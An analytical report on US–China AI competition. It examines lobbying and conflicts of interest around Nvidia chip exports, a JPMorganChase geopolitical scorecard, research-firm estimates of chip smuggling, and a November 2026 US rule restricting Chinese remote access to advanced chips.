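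The containment argument also has a weakness, because China's best models are only months behind the American ones even though its chips are far behind. Chhabra attributes this to distillation, in which Chinese labs copy American models by training their own on the answers. If he is right, chip controls alone can't preserve a large lead. He asked where America would be without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

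The H200 licences could still have mattered a great deal. If ten companies had each bought 100,000, they would have had a million chips, five times what Kessler estimated Huawei could make in 2025. Beijing was reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000, but even that might have matched Huawei's output for the year.

### What investors heard

For investors, the export controls mainly meant lost revenue. *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) repeated management's estimate that Nvidia had lost access to a $50 billion market. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY 2026 Revenue Jumps 69% Despite China Export Setback* listed the H20 restrictions among the "headwinds". Bernstein's analysts estimated that Nvidia would have sold about $23 billion of H20s to China in 2025.

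Some analysts went further and tied the sales to American leadership. Bernstein argued in April that banning the H20 would hand China's AI market to Huawei. On Nvidia's May earnings call, an analyst asked whether Trump's wish for America to win in AI infrastructure would let the company ship a replacement for the H20 to China. Huang answered, "The president has a plan. He has a vision. And I trust him," according to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*. Huang and the analyst both treated a question about sales as part of a national contest. Kress did the same in August when she said, "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy."

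Nvidia's results weaken the argument that America's lead depends on selling to China. In the quarter to July 2026, when hardly any H200s had reached China, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and a profit of about $54 billion, so it did not lack money for research. If demand is anywhere near twelve times supply, as Ives estimates, selling chips to China may also leave fewer for American buyers.

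In November 2025 Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", pointing to its cheap energy and complaining that American states could produce "50 new regulations" on AI. Within hours he said instead that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by attracting developers worldwide. Both claims help Nvidia, because export controls look pointless if China is winning or about to catch up. The claims are hard to reconcile with Huawei's output. But Huang was talking about energy and regulation as well as chips, and Chhabra also thinks China is ahead on energy.

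By April 2026 Huang was calling the loss of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The loss also plainly hurt Nvidia's shareholders, though he was not required to say so.

### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks's financial interests were less obvious. He advised Trump as a part-time "special government employee" while keeping his role at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Transformer describes him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.

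Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver because the interest is judged too small to compromise their work. Sacks received two waivers. The first, in March 2025, covered cryptocurrency and recorded that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. The second covered AI and relied on similar sales.

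*The New York Times* reported on 30 November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. His filings listed hundreds of these as software or hardware companies, although the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. The waivers did not give the value of his remaining investments. Sacks wrote on X that five reporters had spent months on accusations that his team had "debunked in detail". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

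The number of investments is a poor measure of how much Sacks could gain, since a venture capitalist can hold hundreds of tiny stakes through funds. But the main weakness in his defence is that the waivers left out the value of the investments, so the public could not check whether his remaining interest was small.

The conflict is also less direct for chip sales than for regulation. None of the four companies on Transformer's list makes its money selling chips to China. Meta, Amazon and xAI buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, so exports to China could hurt them by tightening supply. Sacks's campaign against state AI laws is a clearer conflict, because lighter rules could raise the value of almost any AI company he had invested in.

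### Anthropic's interest in the controls

Anthropic would also profit from the policy it recommends. Chinese labs give away models that compete with Claude, and tighter controls would make those models more expensive to improve. Anthropic also needs large numbers of chips, so it benefits if fewer go abroad. In his testimony, Chhabra asked the government to buy the best models from "all American frontier AI labs" for the military and intelligence agencies, which would include those of Anthropic, his employer.

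Chhabra cited Anthropic's rank as the world's fourth-most valuable private company as a credential, along with its September 2025 decision to stop serving companies that are majority-owned from China. Andreessen Horowitz had also presented its AI holdings as a credential in its letter to Senator Wiener.

Transformer, drawing on *Wired*, lists him among the officials behind the 2022 controls, which he helped to develop in Biden's White House and later defended for Anthropic. He was therefore well informed about the controls but hardly a neutral judge of whether they had worked. His role in the controls also suggests that he already held these views before Anthropic paid him.

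Anthropic's position conflicts with some of its own interests, whereas Nvidia's position requires no comparable sacrifice from Nvidia. The ban on Chinese-owned customers cost Anthropic revenue, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars according to an executive. Two weeks before the testimony, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Chhabra was arguing against the wishes of a major new investor and supplier.

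### Who persuaded the White House?

The diffusion argument reached the third of the four steps of influence. Huang made it in public and in meetings with Trump. Lutnick and Sacks repeated versions of it, and Trump said in December that the H200 policy would "keep America's lead in AI". AsiaOne reported that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

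Bank analysts made much the same argument, but no official is known to have cited their notes, and officials could hear it directly from Huang. The containment argument had reached the third step under Biden and had many supporters in Congress in 2025, but it did not stop H200 sales to China.

The fourth step, that the decision would have been different without the argument, is doubtful. Nvidia had been making its case long before April 2025, when the same administration restricted the H20 anyway. By July, the trade dispute with China had changed, and China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories need. Lutnick said then that the H20 was part of the deal over magnets, and the H200 decision followed the summit with Xi. The government also stood to collect a share of each sale. A president who wanted a trade deal and the revenue could have approved both chips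 without believing that the sales would help America win the AI race.

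## JPMorganChase's 2026 scorecard of the US–China contest

Supporters and opponents of chip sales disagreed about how America would win the AI race, but both assumed that China was racing too. In May 2026 the Center for Geopolitics, an advisory unit of JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, published *Beyond the Benchmarks*, an attempt to measure how the two countries were doing. It concludes that America has a meaningful lead, though a narrower and more fragile one than most people think. Its claims are far more careful than those of Ives or Andreessen, and much of its evidence suggests that the two countries are trying to do different things.

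### Seven dimensions and one overall lead

The authors compare the countries on seven dimensions, with roughly these results:

| Dimension | What the authors compare | Who they find ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strategy, regulation, talent, trade and investment controls | Mixed: China planned earlier, but US rules leave companies freer |
| Hardware | Chips, chip-making machines, memory, robotics | United States, clearly |
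| Models and software | Performance, data, cost, market share | United States at the frontier, China in cheap open models |
| Energy and resources | Power supply, critical minerals | China, clearly |
| Finance | Venture capital, capital markets, revenue, financial risk | United States, by a wide margin |
| Socioeconomics | Adoption, productivity, lost jobs | Unclear |
| Military and security | Military use, cybersecurity, biosecurity, theft of technology | No decisive shift yet |

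JPMorganChase also charted who is ahead and which way each dimension is moving, and described the ratings as its own qualitative judgements. But it gave no weights, so readers can't see how the ratings add up to an overall American lead.

The weights matter because, according to JPMorganChase, the two governments have different theories of how to win. Washington is betting on the most capable AI, while Beijing is betting on affordable AI throughout its economy and in the countries that buy its technology. A reader who accepts Washington's theory will care most about chips and money, where America is far ahead, but one who accepts Beijing's will give more weight to energy and adoption and may not see an American lead at all.

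JPMorganChase's scorecard also says China is gaining ground in the areas that are "hardest to reverse". That is plausible for energy, since power stations and grids take years to build. It is less convincing for AI models, because customers can switch easily. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, cites data from the coding tool Cursor showing that its most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025.

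### The warning about single models

JPMorganChase warns companies not to judge the contest by the latest model. In its view, DeepSeek's R1 revealed progress in January 2025 that outsiders had missed, but did not change the competition. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, some people in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek". JPMorganChase thinks slower-moving indicators, such as grid capacity and productivity statistics, are better guides to where the contest is heading. It also argues that benchmark scores overstate the practical difference between models, because results depend on the tools around a model and how well a company uses it.

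The advice not to read too much into a single release could have helped investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025. But the scorecard doesn't entirely follow it, since it opens with Mythos and later calls that model the most strategically consequential so far. A single release may matter a great deal if the model can find flaws in power grids and banks faster than their owners can fix them, so the advice works better for market share than for security.

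### Does a company's success depend on its country's?

JPMorganChase's most important claim for clients is that a company's competitiveness is "increasingly correlated" with which country leads in AI. It notes that export controls already limit which chips companies can buy, and that concerns over Chinese access to data forced TikTok, with 170 million American users, to restructure. It expects companies that build on a winning AI platform to do better.

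However, they don't calculate any correlation. The TikTok case shows that a government can badly hurt a foreign company, but it could do that whether or not its country was ahead in AI. Many companies can also use both countries' products. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, and Airbnb presumably benefits when Chinese and American labs compete on price. The claim is stronger for companies that make chips, run cloud services or supply armies, because governments decide where they can sell.

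The claim also suits the Center's business. If every company's prospects depend on the US–China contest, every company needs advice about it.

### Why banks sell geopolitical advice

Lazard launched its geopolitical unit in 2022, about six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to an article summarised in Lazard (2023). Goldman Sachs followed with its Global Institute, which it set up to profit from clients' demand for information, according to CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*. On its *Global Institute* page, the bank promises "analysis and commercial opportunities" and links to a TIME article by the unit's co-head about the stakes of the AI race. The consultancies BCG and Kearney have similar units, according to International Intrigue's *Help! The world is impacting our bottom line*.

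JPMorganChase opened its Center in May 2025 and described it as "a client advisory service". Its head, Derek Chollet, a former chief of staff to President Biden's defence secretary, told McKenna (2025) in *JPMorgan launches ‘lean and mean’ geopolitics arm* that it was "a demand-driven exercise". Most of the staff are former senior policymakers, according to Arena's *Principals*.

Marko Papic, chief strategist at BCA Research, told McKenna that banks would struggle to independently analyse the countries where they do business. A bank that offends a government may lose its place in the next bond auction. He also worried that former officials who had spent their careers protecting American interests would see things too narrowly. The banks' reports compete with the research Papic's firm sells to investors, but his concerns are reasonable. Chollet answered that the Center's job was to "call it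 as we see it".

The staffing also makes the scorecard's influence harder to judge. Officials could have learned something from it, but many of its ideas had already come from officials and from think tanks such as the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND. No official is known to have cited it, so it has reached only the first of the four steps of influence.

### The bank's loans and its disclaimers

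JPMorganChase is among the biggest backers of data centres, according to *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026). It supplied $2.3 billion for the first phase of a campus in Abilene, Texas. Four months later it led a group that lent $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). CoStar identified the campus as the first project of Stargate, the plan Trump announced in January 2025.

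By September 2025, JPMorganChase and MUFG were leading about $38 billion of debt for data centres tied to Oracle in Wisconsin and Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). If the banks charged 1% to arrange this debt, they would share about $380 million.

Unlike a venture capitalist, a lender earns only its interest and fees even if AI succeeds spectacularly, yet it may lose much of its loan if a data centre fails. JPMorganChase therefore has good reason to want a sober picture of the industry, and its scorecard does warn that spending exceeds revenue in both countries and that the American advantage in capital depends on confidence.

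That reason weakens when a bank passes the risk to others. In November 2026, JPMorganChase and Citi were asking investors to take on part of the credit risk of AI loans that would stay on the banks' books, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. Banks do this to make room for more lending, so it doesn't show that they have lost confidence in AI.

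In the disclaimers, the bank says that the material is for general information, that it doesn't guarantee the material's accuracy, and that it isn't recommending any investment. It also says the report did not come from its Research Department, whose views may differ, so the disclosure rules for analysts' notes have little bearing on it. The disclaimers don't mention JPMorganChase's data-centre loans. In a footnote, the bank did disclose that it had been testing Mythos and similar models, and that the authors had used none of what it learned. On the last page, it directs readers who want the Center's services to "bankers or other client advisors".

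The scorecard's preference for lighter regulation is clearest in its scenarios for companies. In the best one, governments compete to encourage innovation and adoption "instead of denial and control". In the worst, regulation slows innovation and security concerns override economic ones. This ranking suits a company that sells or finances AI, although the best scenario also includes military rules that prevent AI from destabilising relations between countries. The scorecard offers little evidence that lighter regulation would lead to either growth or stability.

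### How large the gaps are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary, but these three all put China close behind. Graylin puts the gap at 2–3 months, down from 12–14 months. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put it at "several months or more" (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind.

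America's advantage in computing and money is much larger. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a congressional commission, reports that xAI used about 33 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its biggest 2025 model. The scorecard cites an estimate by the bank's separate Research Department that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies $98 billion. Luong cites a narrower count of large cloud companies, in which the ratio is nearly nine to one. This advantage has produced a lead of only months, probably because Chinese labs have become more efficient, copied American models by distillation and obtained foreign chips.

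China has the advantage in energy. In 2025 it generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with America's 4,670, and Chan says it has added as much capacity in four years as the entire US grid. But about 80% of the capacity China added in 2025 was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time. Chan also cites a forecast that data centres will use only about 9% of US electricity in 2030. America's main difficulty is building and connecting new supply quickly where data centres need it.

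Some of the bank's energy figures make the Chinese advantage look larger than it is for AI. The bank compares average prices of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour in China and $0.18 in America, but it also reports $0.06–0.08 in Dallas, about the same as in China's main data-centre regions. It says American power demand will grow 13–15% a year until 2030, which would roughly double it in five years. That growth rate presumably refers to data centres alone.

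Adoption is the hardest to measure, although it is central to Beijing's strategy. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys by the software company SAS, McKinsey and Microsoft:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
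| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Which country appears to lead depends on the survey, and all three surveys are old for a technology spreading this fast. Even Microsoft's figures imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, because China has many more people. China's lead is clearer in factories, where it had more than five times as many robots as the United States in 2024.

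### Is China running the same race?

China's stated aims support the idea of a race. Under its 2017 plan, China aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its latest five-year plan again gives AI a central place.

American concern about military use is also well founded. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. The American military already uses AI in operations. CNAS, a think tank that specialises in security, writes in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that a dominant AI capability could "substantially alter the balance of power". JPMorganChase sees smaller gains that accumulate, such as in gathering intelligence and choosing targets.

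But wanting to lead in AI is different from racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want "a powerful, general-purpose technology" to improve many industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. In August 2025 China's State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which sets targets for using AI in industry, science, public services and government. Chan contrasted this approach with a race to AGI, in which America's computing power would give it the decisive advantage.

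Translation has added to the confusion. Luong explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means AI that has broad abilities but need not match human intelligence. A reader who sees "AGI" in an English version of a Chinese policy could easily mistake the policy for a plan to build superintelligence.

There is also little sign of a centralised national drive for AGI. Graylin describes Chinese labs as fierce competitors that release open models for commercial reasons, such as attracting researchers or cloud customers. Graylin also says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Luong gives the state a larger role in promoting open models, but says the aim is to spread AI through the economy. Chan compared one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, but that programme aims to make China self-sufficient in chips.

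In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. Sixteen months later, it published a staff paper by Luong that described China's AI effort as organised around adoption. The paper weakens any claim that America must hurry because China is racing to reach AGI too. It doesn't refute the commission's recommendation, since America might want AGI first whatever China is doing.

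### The case that an early lead could still be decisive

People who believe a decisive lead is possible can accept all this and still want to race. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, whatever officials prefer, and Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it sees critical interests at stake. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips. If it was the shortage, Beijing's aims could change once it has enough chips. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to join the race eventually.

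Such beliefs have already shaped policy. According to JPMorganChase's 2026 scorecard, the Biden administration favoured restrictions because it assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first.

Graylin replies that a lead wouldn't last, because software is hard to keep secret and even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The nuclear comparison is weaker if superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, because a four-year lead would then equal 40 years of ordinary progress. At the same pace, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on the lead growing, perhaps because the leader's AI speeds up its own research, and nobody yet knows whether that would happen.

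Armies must also be able to use what the labs build. Graylin writes that certifying a model for the most sensitive American military work can take over 12 months, longer than the current US lead over China. Reports suggested the military planned its recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. A government could shorten certification in an emergency, but it would then be relying on a less tested system in war.

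This disagreement affects safety. CNAS acknowledges that pursuing a lead may cause people to neglect misuse and loss of control, but warns that America could lose its position if it paused entirely until those risks were solved. If China is mainly trying to spread useful AI, a short delay for testing hurts America less than Andreessen suggested. Chan, who also wanted America to win, urged the two countries to consider common safety protocols. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI.

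### Investors back both countries

Investors have not behaved as if only one country could win. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 banks offered more than $30 billion towards a loan for ByteDance, which had first sought $20 billion and eventually borrowed $29.6 billion. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges, with 48 new listings since January 2024, according to CSIS. Even Ives's fund held nearly as much Alibaba as Nvidia.

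Investors who own shares in both countries' companies may still believe the race narrative. Someone who expects a single winner but can't tell which country it will be has good reason to hedge. Lenders can also profit without choosing a winner, since each borrower only has to repay its loan. Both governments restrict this hedging, though. Washington limits American investment in Chinese AI, and Beijing ordered Meta and Manus, an AI company founded in China, to undo Meta's takeover.

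JPMorganChase's own lending has brought it close to the dispute over chips. In 2025, JPMorganChase and Citi lent money to a Southeast Asian data-centre operator that did business with Megaspeed, a company at the centre of a scandal involving Nvidia, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. In November 2026, the two banks added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier to Megaspeed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Export rules can thus affect companies through their lenders as well as their suppliers.

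The rivalry also changes how investors think about a crash. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how a crash could help China. American companies would run short of money, raise prices and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies, with state support and cheaper models, would then win customers in developing countries, who would find it harder to switch suppliers with each system they added.

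Part of this argument is outdated, because it assumed that language models had plateaued and they have improved rapidly since. A crash could still come if revenue disappoints, but China might be less protected from one than the argument suggests. ByteDance borrowed in dollars, many Chinese companies raise money in New York, and Chinese labs learn from American models, so a crash that cut off credit and slowed American research would hurt them too.

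## Paid research firms and the chip rule of November 2026

In November 2026, as JPMorganChase and Citi were adding chip-export terms to a data-centre loan, the US government made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive that month amid scrutiny of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, and had returned by early December. Research firms soon published estimates for investors. In *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as China in 2027, up from 6 times. An investment site described a $70 billion opportunity for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. The government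 gave no estimate of the problem's size, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### What the rule requires

Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to a Chinese-owned company abroad, but not to rent out remote access to them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese lab could therefore legally use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia as long as another company owned them.

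The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, gets around this by controlling the chips instead of the service. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Officials decide on applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner needs a licence too. Centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

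Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have about the same score, so that cluster would have been about 2.7 times the threshold.

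The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system. Unlike training, answering users' questions doesn't take thousands of linked chips, so Chinese companies may still be able to run trained models on chips they rent in small lots from unconnected sites. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build their own there and use them from abroad.

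Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports, so Microsoft can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This suits anyone who wants the world to use American cloud services.

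The rule quickly affected trade. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

### How SemiAnalysis reached its smuggling estimate

The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence starts with customs records. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan, which makes most AI servers, records where it shipped the server. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there.

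That shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that those servers are restricted, because ordinary servers can legally take the same route. SemiAnalysis acknowledges this and turns to prices. The shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000–450,000 per unit, which is what an AI server costs.

This step is fairly convincing. If an ordinary server costs $15,000 and an AI server with eight chips costs $450,000, nearly nine in ten servers would have to be AI servers for the average to be $400,000. Rising memory prices made ordinary servers more expensive in 2026, but not by enough to explain that average.

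But a high price doesn't show that a shipment was illegal, since servers with licensed H200s also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nor does a higher average price than for servers sent to the United States support the claim that "more" of the chips going through Malaysia are AI chips. It means that AI servers are a larger share of the Malaysian shipments, which could still contain far fewer of them than the American ones.

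The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is also much larger than the trade statistics alone support. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. An eight-chip Nvidia Blackwell server draws about 14 kilowatts, so these would need about 0.4 gigawatts, or 0.5 with cooling. The other gigawatt must come from earlier years, from private sources, or from chips that traders re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. Most of the total rests on data that the public can't see, although the team calls the public data "infallible".

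The estimate represents roughly 700,000 to 900,000 chips, close to the 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for buyers with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, according to a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Few of the approved chips had arrived, so if the estimate is right, smugglers supplied China with far more computing power than licensed sellers did.

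### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. On one path, Trump makes deals with China and lets its companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud providers. On the other, the government and Congress strictly enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The results, as the number of times by which America is ahead, are:

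| Path | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium describes strict enforcement as doubling the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12. If America's computing power stayed the same, strict enforcement would have to cut China's in half. This assumes that at least half of China's computing power in 2027 would otherwise come from rented, smuggled or licensed American chips, and that Chinese companies would find few other ways to get them.

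Chinese production and American policy each change the forecast ratio for 2030 by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Rhodium includes scenarios with strong and weak Chinese production under both strict controls and deals, but Huang and others argue that strict controls will make Chinese production succeed. If they are right, the realistic choice is between strict controls with strong Chinese production and deals with weak Chinese production. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so strict controls would give America a larger lead before 2030 but not in 2030 itself.

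Nobody knows how much the controls speed up Chinese production, though Beijing's earlier subsidies suggest that the effect is smaller than Huang implies. Rhodium expects an inconsistent course between the two paths, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

### The $70 billion opening

*U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), published on the investment site 24/7 Wall St., puts a dollar figure on the argument that export controls help China's chipmakers. The figure comes from a Reuters report that Chinese customers wanted more than six million Nvidia cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list price. Castellano says in the article that these are not booked orders, but the headline omits this.

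The larger problem is that the cards appear to be RTX PRO 5500s, which Nvidia may legally sell to China but can't make fast enough. Nvidia's production limits, rather than export controls, created most of that opening. Castellano could reply that Chinese companies want a weaker card only because Washington bars the better ones, and that the November rule will push them to build more data centres at home. Both points are reasonable, but the $70 billion figure measures neither effect.

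The article also cites a scenario from The Information Network, Castellano's own research firm, in which Chinese companies ship about 9 million AI chips a year by 2030, a figure that becomes nearly 10 million a few lines later. The Commerce Department's estimate for Huawei in 2025 was at most 200,000. Other Chinese firms make AI chips too, but output would still have to grow extremely fast to match the scenario. Castellano acknowledges obstacles, including limited manufacturing capacity and the cost of moving away from Nvidia's software.

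### What the firms sell and must disclose

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its data on the chip supply chain. The charts in its article come from two of those products, the Accelerator Model and ChipBook, and only paying readers can see its predictions. A firm that sells an independent count of chips benefits if buyers believe the official count is badly wrong. But subscribers who trade on the data will notice if it keeps misleading them. The firm has also argued for years that chips were leaking to China.

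Rhodium sells research and advice on China, so it gains when clients think American policy is at a crossroads, as the subtitle describes it. Its scenarios don't clearly favour one type of customer, since chip exporters would prefer the deals and some AI developers would prefer the enforcement.

None of these publishers has to disclose as much as a broker's analyst does. FINRA's research rules apply to brokers, and American law generally exempts publishers of impersonal commentary from registering as investment advisers. The summary of Castellano's article contains an advertisement for a retirement guide. The notice on the article discloses that the site may earn money from sponsors' links, but not whether Castellano owns shares in the companies he discusses.

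### Automated research as a reason for controls

Rhodium Group's title refers to recursive self-improvement, another name for the automated AI research that Aschenbrenner expected. Labs have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium says this is not yet possible but may be near.

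Automated research strengthens the case for chip controls if it makes the leader's advantage grow. Automated researchers and their experiments run on chips, so a country with 12 times the computing power could run far more of them. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls therefore argue that America has only a short time to use its advantage. Huang and others see automated research as part of ordinary progress, which leaves less reason to give up chip sales.

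The argument also concerns safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Rhodium summarises the case for pairing such a plan with chip controls: if automated research is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, America can accept them only if China slows down too.

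Rhodium's ratios give a rough idea of how much waiting the controls could offset. At the growth rate for training compute that Andreessen Horowitz cited, 4.1 times a year, halving a lab's computing power sets it back about six months, enough to offset two or three waits of 60 to 90 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Chinese labs have already made up for much of their shortage of computing power. Without controls, a single 90-day wait would use up the three-month lead that Raschka estimated.

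According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping the rules to its own advantage. The accusation fits the plan's testing rules better than its speed limit. A large company can absorb the cost of assessments more easily than a small one, but the speed limit would delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

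Amodei's supporters and critics both base their arguments on China being close behind America in the AI race. His supporters say America must hold China back before it can safely slow its own development. Sacks has argued that America must not slow down at all. A new Chinese model that nearly matches the American ones therefore strengthens both arguments.

Besides chip shortages, an agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down together could also slow China. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rival firms prefer to slow down together when the danger is high enough. Strict controls might push Beijing towards such an agreement, or convince it that America only wants to stay ahead. Rhodium's scenarios leave out a safety agreement, although the rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

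### What moved the rule

In the rule, officials argued that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. They called the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise explains that the rule brings renting into line with physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for ordinary AI.) The announcement doesn't mention Megaspeed, a race or any research firm, but it promises to promote American technology around the world, so it contains the diffusion argument as well as a containment measure.

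The idea came before the scandal. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, meant to close the same loophole, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group of officials was preparing a rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said the rule would cover renting through Singapore and Thailand and that Commerce might consult trade groups in September.

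The scandal probably explains why the rule came out in November and who wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department and several others had wanted to restrict Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Two days later, the Commerce Department said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

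The Commerce Department could also expect hostile hearings after Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. House Democrats soon asked for records of the department's Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). With a new rule, the department could answer the charge that it had done too little.

The administration did not tighten every control. That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed another restriction on companies affiliated with blacklisted firms until 10 January 2027. The H200 licences also stayed in place. If the administration had fully accepted the containment argument, it would probably have tightened those too.

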